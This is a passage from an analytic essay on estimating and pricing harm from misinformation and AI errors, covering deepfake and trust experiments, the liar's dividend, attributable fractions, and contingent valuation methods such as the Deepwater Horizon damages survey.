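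A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and psychologists often call an effect of 0.1 standard deviations small and 0.2 medium. The slides report a fall in trust about half as large as the paper's, probably because the lower figure describes a typical outlet rather than a combined index of trust. The detailed results in the slides imply a fall of about 0.09 standard deviations in the combined index and 0.04 to 0.07 for each outlet.

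The extra visits faded quickly, and from the sixth day onwards the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only heavy readers visited more. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Over five months the newspaper lost roughly 3 percent of the subscribers who took the AI quiz, compared with 4 percent of the others, and Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping the extra subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year. They argue that if fakes make every source less reliable but harm a careful newspaper least, readers may need that newspaper more even though they trust it less.

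A further survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect of the quiz on concern or trust. This suggests that a single quiz does not change attitudes for long. But those respondents were unusually loyal, giving the newspaper an average trust score of 2.997 out of 3, so trust may have changed differently among other readers.

The experiment's quiz made people aware of how hard AI images are to spot, but it did not lead anyone to believe a false news story. Afterwards, both groups returned to an internet with the same number of fakes. The results therefore cannot show how many people AI images deceive, or what deceived people go on to do. Readers also learned about the problem from a newspaper they already trusted. Someone who found out by falling for a fake on social media might lose trust in everything and cancel their subscription.

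Some loss of trust may be healthy. The quiz, for example, lowered trust in TikTok as well as in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. To tell healthy suspicion from damage, researchers have to test whether people can still recognise true stories. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 897 Canadian adults, some of whom watched videos explaining how people can use AI tools to make political disinformation or art. The videos made viewers more likely to call news stories false but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Such warnings could therefore make people doubt true news without protecting anyone from fakes.

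### Politicians who call real evidence fake

Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry about voters doubting what is real as well as falling for fakes. A politician can exploit that doubt by claiming a genuine recording is a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend".

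*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by calling true stories fake. Participants read a written report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed that nobody can know what is true these days or blamed political opponents. After written reports, these responses raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of participants opposing the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent.

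The two responses were much less effective against video. Schiff and colleagues tested both in two experiments, and only one of the four results showed a gain for the politician. The lies did not generally reduce trust in the media. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, adds that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

These findings make it hard to blame the liar's dividend on AI developers. The dividend was largest for written stories, which politicians were calling fake long before anyone could generate a convincing video. AI should matter most for video evidence, where Schiff and colleagues found little effect. However, their last experiments took place in November 2022, and AI video has become far more realistic since.

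Some evidence suggests that video now offers less protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants real video of a politician in a potential scandal, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming* appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that participants rated the politician who lied as more competent and credible than the one who apologised, and were more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video. But an apology confirms the scandal, so part of the gap may be a penalty for apologising. Comparing the politician who lied with one who stayed silent would isolate the benefit of the lie.

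### Multiplying reach by persuasion

Survey experiments measure how content affects the people who see it, but its total effect also depends on how many people see it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, accounted for both. They ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how headlines about Covid-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and weighted each predicted effect by the link's views.

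CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the main figures. Reading a false claim about the vaccine lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Facebook's US users saw links that fact-checkers had flagged as false 8.7 million times. Spread over about 233 million users, that is only 0.037 views each:

0.037 views per user × 1.5 points per view ≈ 0.06 points per user

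Allen and colleagues, who did the calculation link by link, arrived at 0.05 points.

Stories that fact-checkers had not flagged, but that made the vaccine look dangerous, lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 points per user, 46 times the effect of the flagged falsehoods. They were less persuasive per view than the falsehoods, but people saw them hundreds of millions of times. One Chicago Tribune story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Its headline was accurate and said that officials were still investigating the death, but many readers could have concluded that the vaccine was to blame.

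An assessor who counted only false statements would have missed nearly all of this damage. Such an assessor could also miss the harm from a chatbot answer that makes only true statements about side effects but leaves out how rare they are.

The total of 2.28 points is less certain than it looks. Survey participants read a headline because researchers showed it to them, while Facebook users may scroll past it. Adding up every view assumes that a tenth alarming story moves a reader as much as the first. The total also measures intentions to get vaccinated, which may differ from what people do. The comparison between flagged and unflagged content is more robust, because errors would have to be very large to close a 46-fold gap. But it does not show that the flagged falsehoods were harmless in themselves, since flagging may have limited their reach and they might have done much more damage without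 it.

Reach is also the main obstacle for anyone who wants to use a chatbot for political persuasion. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos, with an effect of about 5 percentage points after a month. They then ran an ad on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

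Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the chatbot. They counted all of the chatbot's effect in the survey but only 1 percent of the ads' effect, the lowest figure any of their experts gave. At the median expert's figure of 14 percent, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Under either figure, a campaign has to recruit an audience for its chatbot, but a company whose assistant already answers millions of questions a day does not. Errors in that assistant's answers reach people without any advertising.

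### Whether small effects matter

Sceptics argue that few people see much misinformation and that it barely changes the minds of those who do. Schiff and colleagues summarise research suggesting that fake news makes up a small part of what people read, that strong partisans may consume most of it, and that single messages rarely persuade anyone. Tulin and colleagues cite Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that AI is unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation, but also cite later evidence that AI has increased the scale of some propaganda campaigns. But more propaganda may not reach more readers, and AI text is most common on websites that few other sites link to.

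Effects can also be brief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which damage to politicians' reputations largely disappeared within a week. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the reputations, so a study that measured only belief would have missed some of this temporary harm.

The main reply to the sceptics is that small average effects add up. Chen and colleagues calculate that a YouTube campaign with an effect of 0.05 percentage points would gain 21,000 votes if it reached 42 million people. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 1 percent of a population became 5 percentage points more likely to refuse a vaccine and nobody else changed their mind, the average effect would again be 0.05 points, but there could be an outbreak if those people lived in the same few towns.

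Experiments can hardly settle the argument, because effects this small are almost impossible to detect. Suppose half of a population would normally get a vaccine. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point change, by the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. To detect a change of 0.05 points, they need about 16 million in each.

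A study of a few thousand people that finds no effect is therefore poor evidence that a country has suffered no harm. But the calculation is equally poor evidence that it has, because the figure of 21,000 votes assumes that 1 percent of the survey's effect survives in real life. The figure would be 294,000 with the median expert's estimate of 14 percent, and zero if none of the effect survived. The sceptics are right that nobody has shown large effects of AI misinformation on a whole population. Their evidence is much stronger against claims that AI will swing millions of votes than against the possibility of harm to thousands of people.

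### The attributable fraction

If an assessor knows how much an exposure raises people's risk, a formula from epidemiology gives the share of cases that the exposure caused. The attributable fraction (AF) is the share of cases of a harm in a population that would not have occurred without a given exposure:

AF = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed, and RR (relative risk) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else.

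Suppose a million people take a medicine, and 300,000 of them read an AI answer that exaggerates its dangers. Among those who do not read it, 10 percent stop taking the medicine against their doctor's advice, compared with 11 percent of those who do. Then p is 0.3, RR is 1.1, and AF is 0.03 / 1.03, or about 2.9 percent. Counting people gives the same result. There are 70,000 cases among the unexposed and 33,000 among the exposed. Without the AI answer there would have been 100,000 cases in total, so it caused 3,000 of the 103,000.

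This works only if the two groups would have behaved alike without the AI answer. Confounding occurs when something else affects both who is exposed and who comes to harm. Suppose that 16 percent of people who distrust doctors stop the medicine, compared with 8 percent of other people, whatever they read. Suppose distrustful people are also more likely to ask a chatbot, and make up 37.5 percent of the exposed group but 25 percent of the unexposed group. Then 11 percent of the exposed group and 10 percent of the unexposed group will stop, as before. The formula still gives 2.9 percent, but the AI answer caused none of the 3,000 cases.

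Confounding can also inflate a real effect. If the AI answer raised everyone's risk by a tenth, 12.1 percent of the exposed group would stop. The assessor would see a relative risk of 1.21 and calculate an attributable fraction of 5.9 percent, when the true figure is 3.1 percent. Even putting the correct relative risk of 1.1 into the formula gives 2.9 percent, slightly too low, because the formula assumes that both groups started with the same risk. A second version avoids that assumption by using c, the share of cases who were exposed:

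AF = c(RR − 1) / RR

With 36,300 exposed cases out of 106,300, and the correct relative risk of 1.1, this gives 3.1 percent. The assessor still has to find the correct relative risk, by randomising exposure or comparing people who were equally distrustful to begin with. Confounding can also make the raw figures understate the harm, as it would if chatbot users were more careful patients than average.

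Dividing participants by what they believe can reintroduce confounding into a randomised experiment. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. The choice of image made little difference to how many signed up for the publisher's newsletter. But 47 percent of those who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated, and people who believed they were looking at an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up. Adena and colleagues conclude that the belief drives the behaviour, which may be true, but they randomised only which image people saw. Readers who already distrusted the publisher may have been more likely to suspect the picture and less interested in the newsletter.

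Even a perfectly measured attributable fraction does not identify the victims. In the original medicine example, 33,000 exposed people stop taking the medicine, 3,000 of them (one in 11) because of the AI answer. None of the 33,000 could use these figures to show that they probably stopped because of the answer. A public authority suing over the total harm might not have to prove causation for each person. A New Mexico court has already used attributable fractions to calculate the monetary value of an online harm.

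## Valuing the harm by what people would pay to avoid it

To award damages or set a charge, a court or regulator has to convert an estimate of harm, such as 3,000 people stopping a medicine because of AI answers, into a sum of money. Some of the harm, such as an hour of lost work, has a market price, but a reliable information environment doesn't, because nobody sells it. Economists had the same problem valuing clean rivers and wild birds, and they addressed it by asking what people would give up to protect them.

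### Paying to avoid a loss or being paid to accept it

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain an improvement or avoid a loss. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for the loss. Suppose a household would pay at most $20 a year to keep AI errors out of its search results but want at least $60 a year to tolerate them. Across 100 million such households, the harm is $2 billion a year by the first measure and $6 billion by the second.

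The correct measure of harm depends on what people are entitled to. OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that each measure implies a different property right. If people have no right to reliable search results, they have to buy them, and the correct measure is what they would pay. If they already have that right, the developer is taking something from them, and the correct measure is what they would accept in compensation. Similarly, a court does not value a stolen bicycle by what the owner would pay the thief to return it. Public nuisance claims rest on rights the public already holds, so a plaintiff who established such a right could argue for the second measure, which gives the higher figure.

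The amount people would pay to avoid a harm can differ from the amount they would accept as compensation for it, because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. The gap should be small for something easy to replace, and may be large for a public good with no close substitute.

In practice, researchers nearly always measure willingness to pay, mainly because of a report written after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that assesses damage from oil spills, needed to know whether surveys could measure such damage. It turned to six experts, including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Their *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) acknowledged that compensation was the correct measure for damage that had already happened. It recommended willingness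 to pay anyway, because the panel feared that people asked about compensation would name unrealistically high sums, and it preferred an estimate that was probably too low.

Better surveys may shrink the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. In *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020) asked some Quebec residents whether they would pay to protect northern wetlands and others whether they would accept compensation if the wetlands were not protected. Among respondents who saw at least a moderate chance that the survey would influence the government, willingness to accept was only 1.0 to 1.2 times willingness to pay. Among those who doubted it would have any influence, answers about compensation hardly varied with the sum offered, which produced implausibly large estimates of willingness to accept.

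One study of wetlands cannot establish the ratio for information, but if the ratio were similar, choosing the wrong measure would change the result by at most 20 percent, instead of tripling it as in the example above.

### How economists priced the Deepwater Horizon spill

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people whether they would pay a stated sum for a described public good. Its best-known recent use followed the 2010 explosion of BP's Deepwater Horizon rig, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Fishing crews and hotels could show what they had lost, but many Americans who never visit the Gulf also care whether its dolphins survive. Arrow and colleagues call the value of such things "passive-use" value. Economists can't infer it from spending because it has almost no effect on what people buy.

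The researchers spent more than three years developing a questionnaire that described the change they wanted to value. It covered the state of the Gulf before the spill, the damage to its marshes, wildlife and recreation, and how long each would take to recover. It then described a programme that would prevent the same damage from another spill expected within 15 years. Following the NOAA panel's advice, the researchers asked respondents to value preventing this future loss as a stand-in for the one that had already occurred.

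The researchers then chose a one-time tax on every household as the payment vehicle, the means by which people would pay. If they had proposed a voluntary donation, a respondent could have said yes to get the programme started and later given nothing.

Arrow and colleagues advise against asking people to name their own price, because few people have ever priced a public good and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. They recommend asking people to vote on a fixed price, as in a referendum. The Deepwater Horizon team randomly assigned each of 3,656 respondents one of five tax amounts and one of two lists of injuries. The longer list added injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

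| One-time tax | Voted for the programme, shorter list | Voted for the programme, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2 percent | 57.7 percent |
| $65 | 43.5 percent | 48.8 percent |
| $135 | 35.6 percent | 38.0 percent |
| $265 | 28.3 percent | 34.6 percent |
| $435 | 24.2 percent | 28.1 percent |

A yes vote at $65 shows only that the respondent would pay at least $65. To get a cautious average, an assessor can value everyone at the highest tax they would accept. With the longer list, 57.7 percent accepted $15 and 48.8 percent accepted $65, so about 8.9 percent of people would pay $15 but not $65, and they count as $15 each. Doing the same at every step gives:

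(0.089 × $15) + (0.108 × $65) + (0.034 × $135) + (0.065 × $265) + (0.281 × $435) ≈ $152

The team's own figure was $153. About four-fifths of it comes from the 28 percent of people who accepted the highest tax. If the highest tax had been $265, the same calculation would have given only $105, so a defendant has good reason to examine how the researchers chose the highest tax.

Respondents also need a reason to answer truthfully. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "consequentiality" for a respondent's belief that the answers might influence the decision and that everyone will have to pay if the programme goes ahead. The Deepwater Horizon team sent each household a letter on US Department of Commerce letterhead explaining that the study mattered for policy, and interviewers explained this again in person.

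Some people who value the good still vote no, perhaps because they think BP should pay. Arrow and colleagues want interviewers to ask every respondent the reason for their vote so that researchers can identify these protest answers. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 respondents would pay an average of $20 and the other 400 would pay nothing. The overall average is $12. If 150 of the 400 say that the polluter should pay, leaving them out raises the average to about $14. An assessor should report both figures, because keeping the 150 in treats the good as worth nothing to them, while leaving them out assumes they value it as much as the average remaining respondent.

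The last step is to multiply the amount per household by the number of households. At $153 each, the 112.6 million households that the sample represented would pay $17.2 billion, the figure in the title of Kiderra (2017), *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*. In a lawsuit, the number of households depends on whom the plaintiff represents. A state with 2 million households could count only those households, even if people elsewhere had suffered the same loss.

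Fewer than half of respondents accepted even a $65 tax, so the $17.2 billion does not imply that a majority would have voted for a $153 tax. The $153 average is still the right basis for damages, because damages are meant to cover the losses of everyone affected, including the minority who care a great deal. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for damage to natural resources. The negotiations were confidential, so nobody outside them can tell how much the survey influenced the settlement.

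### Would people really pay?

The economist Jerry Hausman has opposed contingent valuation for decades. According to the OECD, he calls it "hopeless" and argues that respondents "invent their answers on the fly".

One of Hausman's objections is hypothetical bias, which means that people tend to promise more in a survey than they would actually pay. Arrow and colleagues describe a Norwegian study in which people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In a study of two Montana rivers, more people agreed to contribute when the question was hypothetical, but those who agreed offered about as much as real donors gave.

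Defenders reply that such tests involve voluntary payments, while a vote on a compulsory tax gives respondents less reason to exaggerate. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the evidence increasingly supports designs in which truthful answers are in the respondent's interest. That is a good reason to prefer surveys that respondents believe will influence the decision, but this belief doesn't guarantee accurate answers. In the Quebec study, for example, respondents formed their own beliefs about the survey's influence, so those who thought it would affect the government's decision may have differed from the rest in other ways. Arrow and colleagues expected some exaggeration to remain and wanted researchers to offset it with cautious choices elsewhere in the design.

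Hausman also objects that people's answers hardly change with the amount of the good they are asked to value. In one example, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. They may have been paying for the "warm glow" of supporting a good cause, which would not depend on the number of birds. But the researchers had also told them that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 were "about 2%", so both may have sounded like very few.

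The NOAA panel said it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers did not respond adequately to the scale of the damage. Johnston and colleagues say that later research has largely established that contingent valuation can meet this standard. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, support was higher at every tax amount when the list of injuries was longer, and the cautious estimate of the average amount people would pay rose from $136 to $153. Formal tests on the votes supported the difference, though a sceptic might still think $17 is a small addition for dolphins, corals and sea turtles together.

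Surveys about a single cause can also overstate what people would pay. Arrow and colleagues doubt that a household willing to pay $50 to prevent one oil spill would pay $50 for each of the many other environmental programmes it might support. Similarly, someone who would pay $50 a year for more accurate chatbots might not pay another $50 each to address online privacy, scams and children's use of social media. Surveys therefore need to remind respondents, before they vote, of what else they could do with the money.

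Hausman would rather have no number than one from contingent valuation, and prefers to rely on experts. But leaving a harm out of a damages calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero. The NOAA panel's middle position seems right. It held that a careful survey can be "the starting point of a judicial process", and each side can then argue about the survey's flaws.

### What South Koreans would pay for fact-checking

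Jo, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating cost of fighting against fake news during catastrophic situations*, used this method to estimate what people would pay for protection against false news. They surveyed 525 people in South Korea in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, about an imaginary public system that would warn readers about unreliable news sites and articles during national disasters. The system was modelled on a tool from the French newspaper Le Monde, and households would pay for it through their income tax every year for five years.

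Each respondent considered up to two prices. Some saw the lower price first and were offered the higher one only if they accepted. The others saw the higher price first and were offered the lower one only if they refused. Jo and colleagues analysed the answers with a spike model, which allows for a large group of people who would pay nothing. They put that group at about 46 percent and the average willingness to pay at 10,652 won ($9.19) a year, with a margin of error of roughly 1,660 won. People who reported more psychological harm from fake news, had higher incomes or trusted the news media more were willing to pay more.

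To get a national total, Jo and colleagues started with South Korea's 20.9 million households and removed the 45.9 percent that they assumed would refuse to pay, which left 11.3 million:

10,652 won × 11.3 million households ≈ 120 billion won a year

Money due later is worth less today, so they discounted the five annual payments at 4.5 percent a year, for a total of 528 billion won ($456 million). They also calculated that payments of 22.76 billion won a year, continuing forever, would have the same value.

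The paper converts 22.76 billion won to $196 million, which is ten times too much. At its own exchange rate of about 1,159 won to the dollar, the sum is about $20 million. The mistake carries over into the paper's comparison with South Korea's income tax revenue, where the share should be 0.027 percent, not 0.27 percent. The main policy conclusion still holds because the sum in won is about 34 times the roughly 670 million won that the paper counts in government spending on fact-checking for 2020.

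The treatment of people who would pay nothing could matter more. In a standard spike model, the average includes them as zeros. If the 10,652 won is that kind of average, it already accounts for the 46 percent who would pay nothing, and removing them from the household count subtracts them twice. Jo and colleagues describe their average as covering only values above zero, but that could mean either that it excludes people who would pay nothing or that the calculation runs only over positive amounts. The two readings give very different totals.

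| What the 10,652 won represents | Households to count | Total per year | Value of five years' payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average among households that would pay | 11.3 million | 120 billion won | 528 billion won |
| The average among all households | 20.9 million | 223 billion won | 977 billion won |

The published total may therefore be only a little over half of what the survey implies. An assessor would need to recalculate the average from the original answers before using the total.

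Some of the zeros may also have been protests. Jo and colleagues asked people why they refused to pay. Those who could not afford the tax, or saw no need to prevent fake news, gave genuine zeros. But people could also answer that existing taxes should cover the system or that they doubted it would work, and someone could give either reason and still value having less fake news. Jo and colleagues treated all refusals alike when they calculated the national total.

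Even a corrected total would not be the value of the damage from false news, because respondents were valuing one tool that might remove some of the harm, and only in disasters. The study is most useful for showing that people can answer such questions and how much a total can depend on one step in the arithmetic.

### Harm to people who stay off the platform

Studying the choices people make with their own money avoids some of the problems of surveys, but subscribing to a newspaper, for example, usually shows only the private value of information.

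Assenza, Cardaci and Huber (2024), in *Fake News*, measured demand for private protection in an experiment. They asked 2,413 American adults to judge 20 headlines, half of them false. Participants got an average of 12.45 right, compared with 10 expected from guessing, yet 83 percent had rated their ability to spot false information as good or very good. The researchers told a random half of the participants how they had done on the first ten headlines.

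Before and after the test, everyone divided an imaginary $1,000 between consumer goods, health insurance and "misinformation insurance", a service such as a fact-checker that reduces the risk of harm from false information. Participants who learned that they had done worse than they thought put more money into misinformation insurance. Since the budget was imaginary, this is still a stated preference, not evidence of what people would actually buy. But it shows that in any valuation survey, people who don't realise that misinformation fools them will undervalue protection from it.

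An assessor could correct for this by testing respondents before they vote. A defendant would object that the test was designed to frighten respondents. The fairest solution is to test a random half of the sample and report the results for both halves.

Misinformation insurance protects only the buyer, so demand for it leaves out the harm that other people's exposure does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured a similar spillover from social media. They asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and then how they would value having every participating student at their university leave too. The answers could have real consequences, because the researchers planned to select an offer at random and make it to students whose earlier answers implied that they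 would accept.

*Product market traps in social media*, a later account by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), gives the average results. TikTok users would have had to be paid $55 to leave on their own, but they would have paid $24 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Including students who did not use TikTok raised the second average to $43. The corresponding figures for Instagram were $47, $6 and $9.

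TikTok may not make its users better off, even though leaving alone would make a typical user $55 worse off. A conventional valuation would miss this because it would count only the $55, which depends on everyone else still being there. The same user would be $24 better off if everyone left. Together, these figures imply that a typical user would be $79 worse off staying away from TikTok while others used it than if nobody used it. Students most often said that they kept using a platform they wished would disappear because they feared missing out.

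None of this measures what people would pay to avoid misinformation. Students might want TikTok gone for many reasons, and the NOAA panel warned against generalising from college students to other adults. Removing a chatbot would also remove its correct answers, so the right comparison is with a more accurate chatbot. But an assessor could borrow the design by asking people what they would pay to make their own assistant more accurate, and then to make everyone's more accurate. Someone who never uses a chatbot would pay nothing for the first but might pay something for the second, if only because their doctor or neighbours use one.

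### A survey for AI misinformation

A survey could start from the earlier example of an assistant that gets 5 percent of factual answers wrong. Respondents could vote on a standard, enforced by independent testing of real answers, that would cut the error rate to 2 percent for every large AI assistant. Few people have a feel for percentages, so the interviewer would add that someone who asks 10 factual questions a day now gets about 15 wrong answers a month and would get 6 under the standard. The survey should also explain how errors reach people who never use an assistant.

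An annual household tax would be the simplest payment vehicle. With a higher price for chatbot subscriptions, which might seem fairer, people who don't subscribe could vote for the standard knowing that they would never pay. Some people will vote against a tax in protest because they think AI companies should bear the cost, so interviewers would need to ask people why they voted as they did, and assessors would need to report the results with and without the protest votes.

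A second version of the survey could measure willingness to accept. Respondents would imagine that the standard was already law and vote on whether to repeal it in exchange for an annual payment from the AI companies to every household. This version fits a case where the public already holds the right, and it avoids asking victims to pay. But some respondents will see the payment as a bribe and refuse any sum.

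A pilot would help the researchers choose the amounts. The highest should be one that few people accept, which was not true of the $435 in the Deepwater Horizon survey. To test whether answers respond to the size of the improvement, a random half of respondents would vote on a smaller cut, from 5 percent to 4 percent. Five amounts, two sizes of improvement and the two versions of the payment would make 20 groups. With about 365 people in each, as in the Deepwater Horizon survey, the study would need about 7,300 interviews. Ideally, the sponsor would be a regulator with the power to adopt the standard, so that respondents had reason to think their votes mattered.

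The hardest choice is how to describe the errors that the standard would remove. If the survey described them only as "misinformation", one respondent might picture fewer answers that exaggerate the risks of vaccines, while another might picture fewer answers that dismiss those risks. Both might vote to pay $50, but no programme could give both of them what they wanted, so their combined $100 would not be the value of any real change. The Deepwater Horizon team did not have this problem, because respondents all understood "fewer dead dolphins" in the same way.

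People's demand for accuracy seems to depend on whose claims are being checked. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) cites research showing that fact-checking reduces demand for news that matches a reader's ideology and increases demand for news that does not. Assenza and colleagues offered participants "misinformation insurance" partly because they thought the term "fact-checker service" could polarise them.

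Some respondents may regard the standard as censorship and be willing to pay to block it. Suppose half of households would pay $30 for the standard, 30 percent are indifferent, and 20 percent would pay $30 to stop it. The true average is $9, but a survey that records every no vote as zero would give $15. An assessor should therefore ask opponents whether they would pay to block the standard.

The best way to get everyone to value the same thing is to describe errors that people of all political views recognise as errors, such as invented court cases, wrong drug doses and incorrect polling dates. In the pilot, researchers could show sample answers to supporters of each party and keep only the kinds of error that at least 90 percent of each group wanted corrected. After the vote, interviewers could ask respondents for an example of something the standard would change. If supporters of different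 parties still gave very different kinds of example, researchers would need to revise the description.

This narrower description makes the result easier to defend but leaves out much of the harm. For example, political groups would probably disagree about whether the alarming vaccine stories that Facebook's fact-checkers did not flag should count as misinformation. A survey limited to errors that both sides recognise would therefore leave out the value of preventing these stories, although they appear to have done far more damage than the flagged falsehoods.

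## Valuing the harm by losses and the cost of repair

Two methods can value the harm from misinformation without a survey of what people would pay. One adds up the losses that the misinformation caused, and the other adds up the cost of restoring the information environment. Both rely on facts such as the cost of a week in intensive care, which people can agree on even when they disagree about which vaccine stories are misinformation.

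The first method requires a damage function, a chain of estimates linking exposure to changed behaviour, behaviour to outcomes such as illness, and outcomes to money. In the earlier medicine example, AI answers led 3,000 people to stop taking a drug. If one in 20 of them needed a $10,000 hospital stay as a result, the loss would be 150 × $10,000, or $1.5 million.

### What vaccine misinformation cost Canadian hospitals

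The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) contains one of the best-documented damage functions for misinformation. Its expert panel simulated a million people matching the Canadian population aged 12 and over, week by week from March to November 2021. The panel first reproduced what had happened in the pandemic, then reran the model as if people with a particular false belief had been vaccinated as soon as they could.

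The chain starts with surveys. About 2.1 million Canadians were reluctant to get vaccinated and another 2.1 million refused. Of these, 34 percent of the reluctant and 73 percent of the refusers agreed that Covid-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. With that belief gone, 2.35 million more people in the model got vaccinated. In the late summer of 2021, unvaccinated Canadians were 12 times as likely to catch the virus, so the extra vaccinations prevented 198,000 cases, 2,800 deaths and 13,000 hospital stays, including 3,500 in intensive care. An ordinary stay cost about C$13,000 and one with intensive care about C$55,000:

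(9,500 × C$13,000) + (3,500 × C$55,000) ≈ C$316 million

The panel used unrounded numbers and separate costs for most provinces, and arrived at C$299 million.

The panel's weakest assumption is that everyone who held the belief would have agreed to be vaccinated without it, and the panel acknowledged that the model does not establish this. The panel cites an experiment in which five images of vaccine misinformation lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 6 percent. That is good evidence of some effect, but it is far from enough to show that every believer would otherwise have agreed to be vaccinated. Some people may have refused because they distrusted the government and only later decided that the pandemic was a hoax. Others may have concluded, without seeing any misinformation, that the danger was exaggerated.

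The table shows how changing one link alters the C$299 million total. The first new total comes from the panel, and the others are illustrations.

| Change to one link | New total |
|---|---|
| Remove the belief that vaccines cause many covered-up problems, instead of the hoax belief | C$372 million |
| Assume that the hoax belief was decisive for only half of those who held it | About C$150 million |
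| Add C$3,000 in doctors' fees for each hospital stay | C$338 million |
| Add the 2,800 deaths at C$5 million each | About C$14.3 billion |

The second row assumes that savings rise in proportion to vaccinations, which is only roughly true. When the panel modelled everyone accepting vaccination, the number of extra vaccinations was 84 percent higher than in the hoax scenario, but savings were only 29 percent higher (C$387 million in total). Early doses for older people produced much of the benefit. Halving the number of people the belief influenced might therefore cut the savings by less than half.

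The figure in the last row is far larger than the others, and it again depends on people's preferences. A damage function avoids the question of preferences only when its outcomes have a market price. Saving a life has none, so economists usually value it by looking at the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs, or by asking what they would pay for greater safety.

When the panel varied infection rates, vaccination rates and hospital costs, the total moved by less than C$20 million in either direction. The panel did not vary the causal assumption, so this narrow range makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The panel calls its figures conservative because they leave out doctors' fees, long Covid, lost work and the infections that vaccinated people would not have passed on. That description is fair if the causal assumption holds, but if it doesn't, C$299 million could be too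 high even for the hospital costs alone.

A claim against an AI developer would also require establishing what share of these decisions AI output caused. If that share were 3 percent, the developer's part of the hospital bill would be about C$9 million.

### Where the $78 billion came from

Much larger totals circulate with far less evidence behind them. PRSA's *The Financial Drain of Misinformation* (2021), from an association of public relations professionals, said that false and misleading messages online cost the world economy an estimated $78 billion a year. The economist Roberto Cavazos produced that figure for CHEQ, a cybersecurity company that helps online advertisers manage risk, and his employer, the University of Baltimore, publicised it in *Prof. Cavazos* (2019). CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2019) gives the components.

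| Component | Amount | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market losses | $39 billion | 0.05 percent of the $78 trillion value of the world's stock markets |
| Financial misinformation | $17 billion | Losses of US retirement savers who received misleading advice from financial advisers |
| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | A forecast for 2022 of the whole market for social media management and analytics |
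| Public health | $9 billion | The cost of vaccine-preventable disease among US adults |
| Platform safety | $3 billion | Twitter's revenue in 2018, because Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook's safety budget was larger |
| Political spending | $0.4 billion | 2 percent of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $0.25 billion | Apparently, the $235 million that extremist and disinformation sites earn from advertising |

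Half of the total depends on the 0.05 percent figure. CHEQ describes it as the share of market value "at risk", based on past cases, but shows no calculation. Its main case is a mistaken ABC News report in December 2017 that Michael Flynn would testify against Donald Trump, after which the S&P 500 index lost $341 billion in value within half an hour. MediaPost's *Do Not Conflate Mistakes With Fake News* objects that this was an honest error by journalists. The loss had shrunk to $51 billion by the time ABC retracted the story. When a false report briefly lowers a share price, the people who sell lose money to the people who buy from them. Society loses only if the episode does further damage, for example by making investors more reluctant to fund companies.

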